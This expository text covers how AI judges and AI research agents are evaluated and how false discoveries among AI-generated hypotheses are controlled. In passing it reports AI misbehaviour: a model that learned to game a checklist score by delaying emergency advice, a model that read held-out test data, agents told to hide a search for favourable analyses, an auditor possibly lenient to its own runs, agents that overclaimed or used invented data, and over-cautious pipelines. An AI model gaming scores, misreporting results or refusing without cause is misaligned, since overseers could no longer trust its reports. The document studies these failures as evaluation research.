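|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, 902 candidates changed from refuted to confirmed, and none changed the other way. Neither 9.3% nor 79.0% is the true share, because they rest on different definitions of an error. Two vendors could therefore report error rates of 28% and 97% for the same product.

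Using the same instruction for every product makes a comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on which instruction is used. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates confirmed was 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient one, the largest ratio was 1.2, and two of the three scribes switched ranks.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to the census raised the share of confirmed candidates only from 9.3% to 10.3%. A panel of judges, often proposed as a safeguard, can correct one judge's mistake only if enough of the others don't make it.

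Suppose 100 notes are unsafe and each of three judges misses 20 of them. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same note only about once, and a majority vote will miss about 10. Now suppose that 15 of each judge's 20 misses are the same 15 notes, perhaps because those notes leave out a follow-up instruction. All three judges will then miss those 15, a majority vote will miss about 16, and a fourth judge with the same weakness will miss the same 15. Failing a note whenever any judge flags it also increases false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of safe notes, at least one of three independent judges will flag about 14% of them.

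The evidence so far is closer to the second case. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that in the evaluation of decision support for children, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did. *llm judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* describes a similar result for clinical summaries, where several AI agents judging together did not beat the best single judge.

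Some designs deal with one source of shared error, the tendency of models to favour answers from their own family. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, no judge on the panel graded a model from its own developer. When the panel reached no majority on a critical item, another model decided. That helps with disputed items, but an item that every judge got wrong never reached the deciding model. Finding such items requires comparing the panel's judgments with independent labels, including where the judges were unanimous, much as the paired-error audit does for a clinician and a model.

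### Choosing or training a system by a judge's scores

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers use its scores to decide which system to release. Suppose a team compares two prompts for an AI scribe on 1,000 notes each, using a judge that catches 90% of wrong statements and no omissions:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a wrong statement | 100 | 40 |
| Notes with an omission | 50 | 150 |
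| Notes the judge flags | 90 | 36 |
| Notes with either error | 150 | 190 |

The judge gives prompt B a better score than prompt A, although prompt B is worse. If the team had tested only prompt A, the judge would have understated its errors by 60 notes, but it understates prompt B's by 154. Choosing by the judge's score favours versions whose errors the judge cannot detect, and the more versions a team tries, the more likely it is to find such a version. Training a model on the scores strengthens this effect, because training repeatedly adjusts the model's answers towards whatever the judge rewards.

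The winning score is therefore no longer independent evidence that the system is good. Testing on fresh cases removes the luck that Meehl warned about when picking the best of many guessers, but if the same judge grades those cases, prompt B will win again.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite cases where this seems to have happened. In one, developers trained a model using a score that totaled points from a medical checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and made up the points with extra advice. By physicians' criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training. In another case, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and by 13.1 according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by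 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The researchers tested only the models' answers, so the effects on patients are unknown.

### Testing outside the loop

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that developers compare a changed system with the version it would replace on a *sealed test set*, which contains cases that nobody used in development. Developers should set the criteria for success beforehand. A sealed set loses its value once people revise the system in response to its results, even if they never look at individual cases. Developers therefore need new cases for the release decision or a rule that limits how often they can test.

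The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the system. They should not know which system wrote an answer or what score the judge gave it, since clinicians who see an AI system's opinion tend to shift their own towards it.

After release, clinicians should keep reviewing a random sample of the outputs that the AI judge passed. If they see only cases where the judge is uncertain or several judges disagree, they will miss the errors that the judges fail to recognise. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 notes, and clinicians confirm errors in 200 of them. They also read a random 300 of the 9,500 passed notes and find errors in 6, or 2%. That suggests about 190 errors among the 9,500, so the judge caught 200 of roughly 390, a sensitivity of 51%. With only 6 errors in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 33% and 74%, but without the sample the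 hospital could not estimate it. If clinicians label a random sample of all notes, prediction-powered inference can use those labels to correct the judge's estimate of the overall error rate, but it cannot identify which passed notes are wrong.

These results apply to one version of the judge, including its model, prompt and criteria. When its scores change, the cause may be the system it grades, the patients, or an update to the judge itself. Having the judge regrade an old set of clinician-labelled notes helps to separate these causes. The notes haven't changed, so a clear shift in the grades suggests a change in the judge. Stable grades on old notes do not show that the judge works on this month's patients, so clinicians still have to label some new notes.

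## Testing many AI-generated hypotheses while limiting false discoveries

A clinician or an AI judge can say whether a hypothesis sounds plausible, but finding out whether it is true requires data. AI systems can now run statistical tests almost as fast as they propose hypotheses, and running so many tests can produce many false discoveries even when each test is sound.

Suppose a system tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight and 5% of them are true. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, it accepts 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and 95 of the 1,900 false ones, so 54% of its discoveries are false. This share is 1 minus the positive predictive value, with power in place of sensitivity. Writing *b* for the base rate of true hypotheses and α for the threshold,

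false share of discoveries = α(1 − *b*) / (α(1 − *b*) + power × *b*).

If half of the hypotheses were true, only 6% of the discoveries would be false, so a system that proposes better hypotheses makes fewer false discoveries. But *b* is usually unknown, so statisticians have looked for rules that limit false discoveries whatever its value.

The oldest rule, the *Bonferroni correction*, limits the chance of making even one false discovery by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, calculates that without a correction this chance exceeds 64% after 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, and 99% after 100. For 2,000 tests, the correction lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.000025, which is too strict to detect most true effects.

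Researchers choosing leads to follow up can usually tolerate a few false ones, so they can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted claims, or discoveries, that are false. This rate is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the whole procedure, where V is the number of false discoveries, R is the total number of discoveries, and V/R counts as zero when there are no discoveries.

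### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control the false discovery rate in 1995. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the *k*-th one with *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is at or below its limit, and accept the hypotheses with the *k* smallest p-values. With five hypotheses and *q* = 5%, for example:

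| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below its limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.310 | 0.05 | No | No |

The second hypothesis has a p-value above its own limit, but the procedure accepts it because the third hypothesis meets its limit. To see why this is reasonable, suppose we accept every hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.028. If all five null hypotheses were true, we would expect 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 p-values that low. There are three, so we estimate that 0.14/3, or 4.7%, of the accepted hypotheses are false discoveries. Raising the cutoff to 0.045 would add a fourth hypothesis but increase the estimate to 0.225/4, or 5.6%, which is too high. A Bonferroni correction would accept only the first hypothesis.

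If the test statistics in the overnight run follow a normal distribution, the three rules give roughly these results:

| Rule | Highest p-value accepted | True discoveries | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 80 | 95 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 0.00075 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.000025 | 8 | 0.05 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure removes nearly all the false discoveries but loses about two-thirds of the true ones. Recovering those without accepting more false ones requires collecting more data or proposing better hypotheses.

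The procedure's guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Hypotheses that one AI system proposes about one dataset can depend on each other in more complicated ways.

### Hypotheses that keep arriving

An AI system that chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result needs an immediate decision on each one, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't accept any hypothesis until it has every p-value. *Online* procedures decide immediately and control the false discovery rate however long the sequence gets.

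One such procedure is LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), by Javanmard and Montanari, which treats the threshold as spending from a budget. The budget starts at W₀, which is less than the target rate α, and each discovery adds α − W₀ to it. Fixed weights γ(1), γ(2) and so on, which add up to at most 1, spread each amount over later tests. The threshold for test *t* is

W₀ × γ(*t*) + (α − W₀) × the sum of γ(*t* − *s*) over all earlier discoveries,

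where *s* is the position of each discovery in the sequence.

A true null hypothesis produces a false discovery with probability equal to its threshold, so the expected number of false discoveries is at most the expected sum of the thresholds. With R discoveries, the thresholds sum to at most W₀ + R(α − W₀), which is at most αR when R ≥ 1. On average, then, false discoveries make up at most a share α of all discoveries.

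Sargsyan illustrates the procedure with five attempts to improve a program that classifies wines, using invented p-values, α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first discovery raises the next threshold about ninefold, and the effect then fades. The order of the hypotheses therefore matters, because a true hypothesis tested after a long run of failures must meet a much stricter threshold than it would just after a discovery.

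In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, testing at a fixed 5% threshold detected 64% of the true effects but had a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced the rate to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but detected only 29% of the true effects. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops newer procedures for the same setting, in which a scientist or a language model keeps generating hypotheses in response to earlier results.

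An AI system could also ignore the procedure. Sargsyan's software prevents it from testing a hypothesis without updating the budget, and runs a statistical test fixed in advance instead of one the AI system writes. Each hypothesis gets its own portion of held-out data, so earlier results cannot influence its p-value. With 2,000 hypotheses, however, each gets only a two-thousandth of that data.

Sargsyan also checked part of the mathematics in Lean, a proof assistant. The Lean proof for the version of LORD described above covers the *marginal* false discovery rate, which is the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of discoveries. This can differ greatly from the ordinary false discovery rate, which is the average share of discoveries that are false. If a system makes one false discovery on Monday and 99 true ones on Tuesday, 1% of its discoveries are false, but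 the average of the two daily shares, 100% and 0%, is 50%. The Lean proof for the ordinary rate applies only when thresholds do not depend on earlier discoveries. For thresholds that do, Sargsyan relies on Javanmard and Montanari's conventional proof.

These proofs don't help if the p-values are wrong. Sargsyan's original software compared classifiers with a common t-test that treated overlapping portions of the data as independent. When there was no real difference, a test of this kind rejected the null hypothesis 37% of the time instead of 5%. In a trial on real wine data, it gave three of five hypotheses p-values below 0.0001, low enough for LORD to accept them. A valid test on separate data gave no p-value below 0.125.

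An AI system can also make p-values meaningless by reading the held-out data. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs that would score as high as possible on held-out data, and told it to load any such data it could find. Every working program read the held-out data file, but none could when Sargsyan ran them in an isolated environment without the file. Programs written under ordinary instructions never tried to read it, although its location was available to the model. The main software does not yet use the isolated environment.

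### Choosing candidates for a laboratory test

Researchers sometimes have to choose which of many candidates to test in expensive experiments. A drug company might have a model that predicts how well each of 5,000 compounds will kill a bacterium, but only enough money to test a few hundred. *Conformal selection*, which Jin and Candès introduced in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), selects compounds to test while limiting the expected share that are inactive.

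The company needs compounds whose activity it has already measured and which played no part in training the model. For each new candidate, it counts the inactive compounds in this set that the model scored at least as high. With *n* measured compounds, the candidate's *conformal p-value* is

(1 + number of inactive compounds with an equal or higher score) / (*n* + 1).

The company then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to these p-values. Suppose that *n* = 999 and that nine inactive compounds scored at or above some cut-off. A candidate at the cut-off has a p-value of 10/1,000, or 1%, so we expect at most about 50 of the 5,000 new compounds to be inactive and score that high. If 500 of the new compounds score that high, up to about 10% of them will be inactive. The company can test all 500 if it accepts a 10% false discovery rate.

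This works even if the model is poor, although the list will then be short or empty. The company also needs enough measured compounds. With only 99, no p-value can be below 1%, so at a 10% target the procedure selects either none of the 5,000 candidates or at least 500.

The guarantee assumes that the measured compounds resemble the new ones. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows that it still holds when inactive compounds are more common among the measured compounds than among the new ones, provided that inactive compounds score similarly in both groups. The guarantee can fail in the opposite case, which is quite likely because researchers tend to measure compounds they already think promising. If half of the measured compounds were inactive but 95% of the new ones were, the list of 500 would contain about 95 inactive compounds, or 19%, instead of 50.

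*A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) uses the same idea to select patients who are likely to benefit from a treatment. The method suits compounds and patients because researchers can measure the same outcome for many similar cases. It is much harder to apply to hypotheses such as the one about CDO1 because nobody has a large set of comparable hypotheses with known answers.

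### E-values

A single hypothesis may also need several tests, and researchers may want to decide after each one whether to continue. Doing this with ordinary p-values raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher collects data in five equal batches, tests all the data so far after each batch and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is about 14%.

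An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the amount a gambler ends up with after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse than fair if the null hypothesis is true. A large amount is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

The gambler can then stake all the winnings on the next experiment, which multiplies the e-values. If the null hypothesis is true, someone who has $5 and makes another such bet still expects to have at most $5 afterwards. The product is therefore also an e-value, as long as each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened before. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called *Ville's inequality*. As *The Look-Elsewhere Effect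 in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains, a researcher can check the product after every batch of data and reject the null hypothesis as soon as it reaches 1/α. At α = 0.05, the gambler has to turn $1 into $20.

Researchers can convert a p-value into an e-value with a formula chosen in advance, such as

e = 1/(2√p).

If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of 1/(2√p) is 1. If two experiments give p-values of 0.01 and 0.04, their e-values are 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 and 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5, and the product is 12.5. This is enough to reject the null hypothesis at α = 0.1, which requires 10, but not at α = 0.05, which requires 20.

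This flexibility requires much stronger evidence. Fisher's method, an older way to combine independent p-values, gives a p-value of 0.0035 for the same two experiments, but it is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of experiments beforehand. A single experiment needs a p-value of 0.0025 to produce an e-value of 10. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and lowers the combined e-value.

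Multiplying e-values is wrong if they come from overlapping data, because the second bet is no longer fair given the first result. Averaging them is valid under any dependence, but in the example the average is only 3.75.

E-values can be used to audit AI systems as well as to test scientific hypotheses. The method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose cases based on earlier results and stop at any time. An auditor who planned to read 300 clinical notes could extend the sample without giving bad software extra chances to pass.

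Being able to stop at any time doesn't solve the problem of testing many hypotheses. Among 1,900 true null hypotheses, up to 95 products may still reach 20. The *e-BH procedure* is a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses e-values. It sorts *K* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k* × (the *k*-th largest e-value) ≥ *K*/α.

For five hypotheses and α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 50. If the e-values are 60, 40, 22, 8 and 0.5, the products are 60, 80, 66, 32 and 2.5, so the procedure accepts the first three. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) notes that e-BH controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another, which suits hypotheses that one AI system proposes about related data. But accepting 50 of 2,000 hypotheses at 5% requires strong evidence, with an e-value of at least 800 for each. Under the formula above,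 a single p-value would have to be below 0.0000004 to give an e-value that large, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept the same 50 at p-values up to 0.00125.

### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values in POPPER, a system in which language models test hypotheses written in ordinary English. One of their examples is "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. No single test corresponds to this sentence, so POPPER breaks it into smaller claims:

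1. A *design agent* proposes a sub-hypothesis that existing data could test, along with its null hypothesis. For example, the activity of ZAP70 correlates with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent knows which data tables exist but has not analysed them.
2. A *relevance checker*, another language model, scores how strongly the test bears on the main hypothesis. POPPER discards proposals with low scores.
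3. An *execution agent* writes and runs code to carry out the test, and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER declares the main hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

For ZAP70, the researchers set α at 0.1, so the combined e-value had to reach 10. A test for physical contact between proteins gave p = 1.0, which lowered the total from 1 to 0.5. A correlation test gave p = 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, which raised the total to 2.67. A third test failed to run. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, gave p = 0.00047 and took the total past 10. Huang and colleagues report a final total of 30.78. The three p-values alone give about 61.5, so POPPER apparently counted the failed test as an e-value of 0.5, a conservative choice.

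POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has *no* role. Despite the method's name, this differs from the philosopher Karl Popper's recommendation, which was to try to refute the hypothesis itself. A failed prediction, such as the one about physical contact, only halves the evidence, and later successes can outweigh it.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics. TargetVal contains 22 tables of biological data with about 85 million records. For each of two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, it supplied 20 genes that earlier laboratory experiments had linked to the protein. To create hypotheses that were known to be false, the researchers shuffled columns of the data at random, which breaks the links between genes and their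 measurements. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and averaged five runs at α = 0.1. The table compares POPPER with two altered versions:

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False hypotheses validated** | | | |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
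| **True hypotheses validated** | | | |
| POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance checker | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |

POPPER's error rates are close to or below the 10% target, while the altered versions exceed it everywhere. But the result depends on the model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2.

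Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tested two hypotheses each about interleukin-2. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, though POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. But only nine of the 18 tasks involved false hypotheses. Even someone who made no errors on those nine could have a true error rate as high as 28%, so the study is too small to show that POPPER is as reliable as the experts.

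### What POPPER's guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER validates a false hypothesis with probability at most α if certain assumptions hold, but their results suggest that the assumptions often fail. If every p-value were valid, the product of up to three e-values of the form 1/(2√p) would reach 10 in fewer than 2% of cases where the null hypothesis was true. On DiscoveryBench, which allowed up to three tests, it did so in 10.3% of such cases. The error rate stayed near the 10% target because converting p-values to e-values is conservative enough to offset many faulty tests. That margin is useful, but it is not guaranteed to be enough with a different model or different data.

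The proof requires valid p-values. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near a gene called RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell. The p-value was tiny but had nothing to do with interleukin-2. Huang and colleagues classified 128 failed runs, mostly with the help of another language model, and found that misinterpreted p-values were the most common problem, at 35.9%. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current AI agents can make subtle errors even on well-defined statistical tests. An agent that tries several analyses and reports the best one would also produce invalid p-values.

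The proof also requires that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every sub-test is true. The correlation test for ZAP70 probably fails this requirement. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in certain immune cells, so their activity will tend to rise together in tissues where those cells are common, whether or not one regulates the other. The relevance checker is supposed to reject such tests, but it is somewhat lenient. It rated about 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

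The measured error rates provide little information about this problem because shuffling the data removes the correlation that comes from shared cell types along with any real effect. This made the false hypotheses in the experiment easier to reject than false hypotheses tested on unshuffled data would be. A harder test would use unshuffled data on genes that are active in the same immune cells but do not regulate interleukin-2, according to laboratory experiments.

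Finally, *the data in a test must not have influenced the choice of that test*. POPPER tries to ensure this by hiding the data from the design agent, although the prompt in the paper's appendix includes example rows. It cannot hide what the language model learned in training, which may include papers that analysed the same public databases. If the agent proposes a test based on a correlation reported in such a paper, the p-value will be too low. The same problem can arise when someone tests a hypothesis on the dataset it came from, as in the CDO1 test.

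Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to each false hypothesis separately, not to the list of validated ones. Huang and colleagues point out that if every hypothesis given to POPPER is false, every one it validates is false too. At POPPER's measured rates for interleukin-2, the overnight run of 2,000 hypotheses would produce 58 true discoveries and about 156 false ones, so about 73% of the discoveries would be false. Huang and colleagues suggest applying e-BH to POPPER's final e-values but leave testing this to future work.

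### Pipelines that abstain

Many AI research systems rely on models criticising one another's claims, which gives no statistical guarantee. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether this reduces false discoveries. One model proposes a claim, and others criticise and try to refute it. The benchmark used five language models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of whether an idea was new.

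Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and often answered "uncertain". In many conditions the pipeline accepted no claims, so the share of accepted claims that were false was undefined. The usual convention would set the false discovery rate to zero, which would look perfect even though the pipeline had made no discoveries. Any report of a low rate should therefore include the number of true claims the system accepted.

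By contrast, GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims as valid, with a false discovery rate of 75%. Its approval, like that of the most lenient AI judges, therefore added almost no information. Repeatedly asking the models to refine their own answers increased every model's false discovery rate.

### Claims about how AI models behave

Researchers also use AI systems to generate hypotheses about other AI systems, such as "this model writes longer recipes in French than in English". A few striking examples can suggest a pattern that does not exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined methods in which a language model questions another model and reports patterns in the responses. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

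They then spent half of each method's questions on finding patterns and the other half on testing them, and applied e-BH to the results. This reduced the false discovery rate to around the 10% target but cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. In some tasks the rate still exceeded the target, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

Part of the loss comes from having to set the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If researchers allow for 100 and test only 40, e-BH requires 2.5 times as much evidence as it would if they had set the maximum at 40. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. Letting that number depend on the results would normally invalidate the guarantee. To avoid this, the standard form of DISCO limits what the system that chooses hypotheses can see to a rough category for each hypothesis's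 evidence so far. It also stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value is high enough or it has had a fixed number of tests. In experiments with text and image models, DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods while keeping the false discovery rate within the target.

Model behaviour is unusually easy to test this way, because researchers can get fresh data by asking the model more questions. Madras and colleagues checked each discovery with 100 new questions, which would be much harder for a claim about tumours. But a pattern may depend on how the researchers worded their questions, and repeating the test with similar wording would not reveal this.

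### The list and the single claim

When a procedure controls the false discovery rate at 5% and its assumptions hold, the lists it produces will on average contain at most 5% false claims. A particular list can contain more. For example, the average is 5% if 19 lists contain no false claims and a twentieth contains only false claims.

The claims on a list also differ in strength. In the overnight run, Benjamini–Hochberg would accept about 30 hypotheses, of which just under 5% would be false on average. Under the same normal distribution, a claim that only just makes the list, with a p-value of 0.00075, has about a 13% chance of being false, while one with a p-value of 0.000007 has a 0.6% chance. We can calculate these chances only because the example is invented, so we know the true share of correct hypotheses and the power of the tests. A researcher with a real list doesn't know these values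 and can't tell from the 5% how far to trust any one claim.

An AI system can also lower the average share of accepted claims that are false without making its interesting claims more reliable. If it adds many hypotheses already known to be true, the procedure will accept them, and the longer list can then include more false claims about everything else. Selecting claims from the list afterwards can cause a similar problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 accepted claims are false and a journal publishes the ten most surprising. Surprising claims are more likely to be false, so all five could be among the ten, and half of the published claims would be false.

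Finally, a "true discovery" in these calculations is only a rejected null hypothesis that is false. As with CDO1, it may support a correlation without showing that the gene *regulates* anything, and correcting for the number of tests cannot show that either.

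## Reanalysing data and running experiments on AI-generated hypotheses

Corrections for multiple testing only work if we know how many tests the analyst ran, which is hard when an AI agent can analyse one dataset in hundreds of ways overnight and report a single result. Every analysis involves choices that a competent statistician could defend, such as which people to exclude, which variables to adjust for and what to do about missing values. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called these choices *the garden of forking paths*.

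Suppose a hypothesis is false, and an agent runs 100 analyses of the same data, each with a 5% chance of giving a significant result in the predicted direction. Because the analyses share their data, their results are correlated. If the correlation between any two test statistics is 0.8, the chance that at least one analysis gives a significant result is about 28%.

If one hypothesis in ten is true and a single analysis has 80% power, 64% of the significant results from one planned analysis are true discoveries. If the agent instead searches 100 analyses for a significant one, that share falls to 28%. A reader who sees only the reported analysis cannot tell which figure applies.

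### How much defensible analyses disagree

Human analysts also disagree. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with AI agents on three datasets:

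| Dataset | Question |
|---|---|
| The soccer records | Do referees give more red cards to players with dark skin? |
| A randomised trial with programmers | Do coding tasks take longer with AI assistance? |
| American election surveys | Do the policy views of people who watch more TV news fit their ideology more closely? |

Every agent had to estimate the same quantity for a given dataset, so their disagreements could not come from answering different questions. The experiment used four language models and five prompts. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one as probably true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme one also told it not to mention the search in its report. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%).

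Even among the runs that passed, some estimates from the election surveys were positive and others negative. The prompt greatly affected the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most extreme search prompt than with the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. Simply describing the hypothesis as true or false made a modest difference. The choice of model also mattered, especially for the soccer and programming data.

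The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two search prompts, compared with 21% to 23% under the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. In under 1% of analyses, the agent confused the direction of the effect, for example by reporting support when its own estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not catch these errors consistently, so Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a simple program that compared the estimate's sign with the prediction.

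The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analyst models. It rejected only 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other models. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have been lenient towards analyses like its own. Bertran and colleagues say that how to evaluate such auditors remains an open question. Even a perfect auditor of single transcripts would not detect that a user had run fifty agents and kept only the most convenient report.

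They propose publishing the whole range of results along with the exact prompts. Agents can also test how much a published result depends on choices the paper doesn't report. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams in the soccer study and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices probably mattered little. But runs that agree are not independent replications, because they all use the same data, and any bias in data collection will affect every run.

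### Verdicts that go beyond the statistics

An agent can also calculate a statistic correctly and then claim more than it supports. Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, measured how often this happens in a system of that name, in which language-model agents test hypotheses about heart and brain scans. The agents plan a study, measure the scans, run the statistics and answer "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". A fixed rule, whose result the agents don't see, separately labels the statistics:

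- *Supported* means that p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the predicted direction.
- *Refuted* means that there is a significant effect in the opposite direction, or no significant effect although the study had at least 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest.
- *Underpowered* means that there is no significant effect and the power was below 80%.
- *Invalid* means that the data cannot test the hypothesis or the analysis failed.

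An *overclaim* is a "yes" when the label is not "supported". In a test of 64 hypotheses, each run ten times, VERITAS had an overclaim rate of 20.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and 7.2% with smaller models that a hospital could run itself. GPT-5.2 alone, with one attempt at writing the code, had a rate of 45.4%.

The smaller models' statistics led to a wrong "refuted" label in 24.2% of the relevant runs, compared with 12.6% for the larger models, and their code used invented data more often (10.9% against 3.6%), so they were not better analysts. An agent that seldom finds an effect has few chances to overclaim, so its overclaim rate should be reported with its rate of missed effects.

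The test also shows why an auditor should check the statistics as well as the verdict. On the five hypotheses that required the most advanced statistics, single models gave the right verdict in up to 92% of runs, but their statistics never received the right label. All five hypotheses were true, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on verdicts.

The VERITAS rule would label the Kosmos hypothesis about DNA repair genes "underpowered", because four cell lines are too few to refute it. But a "supported" label still means only that one analysis was significant, so the rule doesn't address the problem of agents that try many analyses.

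### Random genes as a baseline

A significant correlation may also be unremarkable, which is why Nusrat and Nusrat compared each Kosmos proposal with random genes. For the DNA repair hypothesis, the procedure was:

1. For each of the four cell lines, average the activity of the five repair genes before irradiation.
2. Average the increase in nine genes that p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage, switches on. The measurements came from six hours after irradiation.
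3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two averages. It was −0.40, so lines with more active repair genes responded slightly less.
4. Replace the five repair genes with five random genes and repeat the calculation 10,000 times.

The repair genes did no better than chance, since 75.6% of the random sets had a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Counting gives almost the same figure, because 18 of the 24 possible orderings of four items (75%) produce a rank correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction.

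The full audit gave these results:

| Kosmos's proposal | Data | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict recurrence, by size of effect | 248 patients | 37.4% |
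| The same twelve genes, by ranking of patients | 248 patients | 1.7% |

Only CDO1 clearly survived. Its result also remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five tests, which raises its p-value to about 0.02. The same correction raises the p-value for ranking patients to 0.08.

Comparing a gene with random genes matters most when nearly every gene correlates with the outcome, as in the prostate data. It made little difference for CDO1, where an ordinary correlation test gives a p-value of about 0.0025 and the comparison with random genes gives 0.0039.

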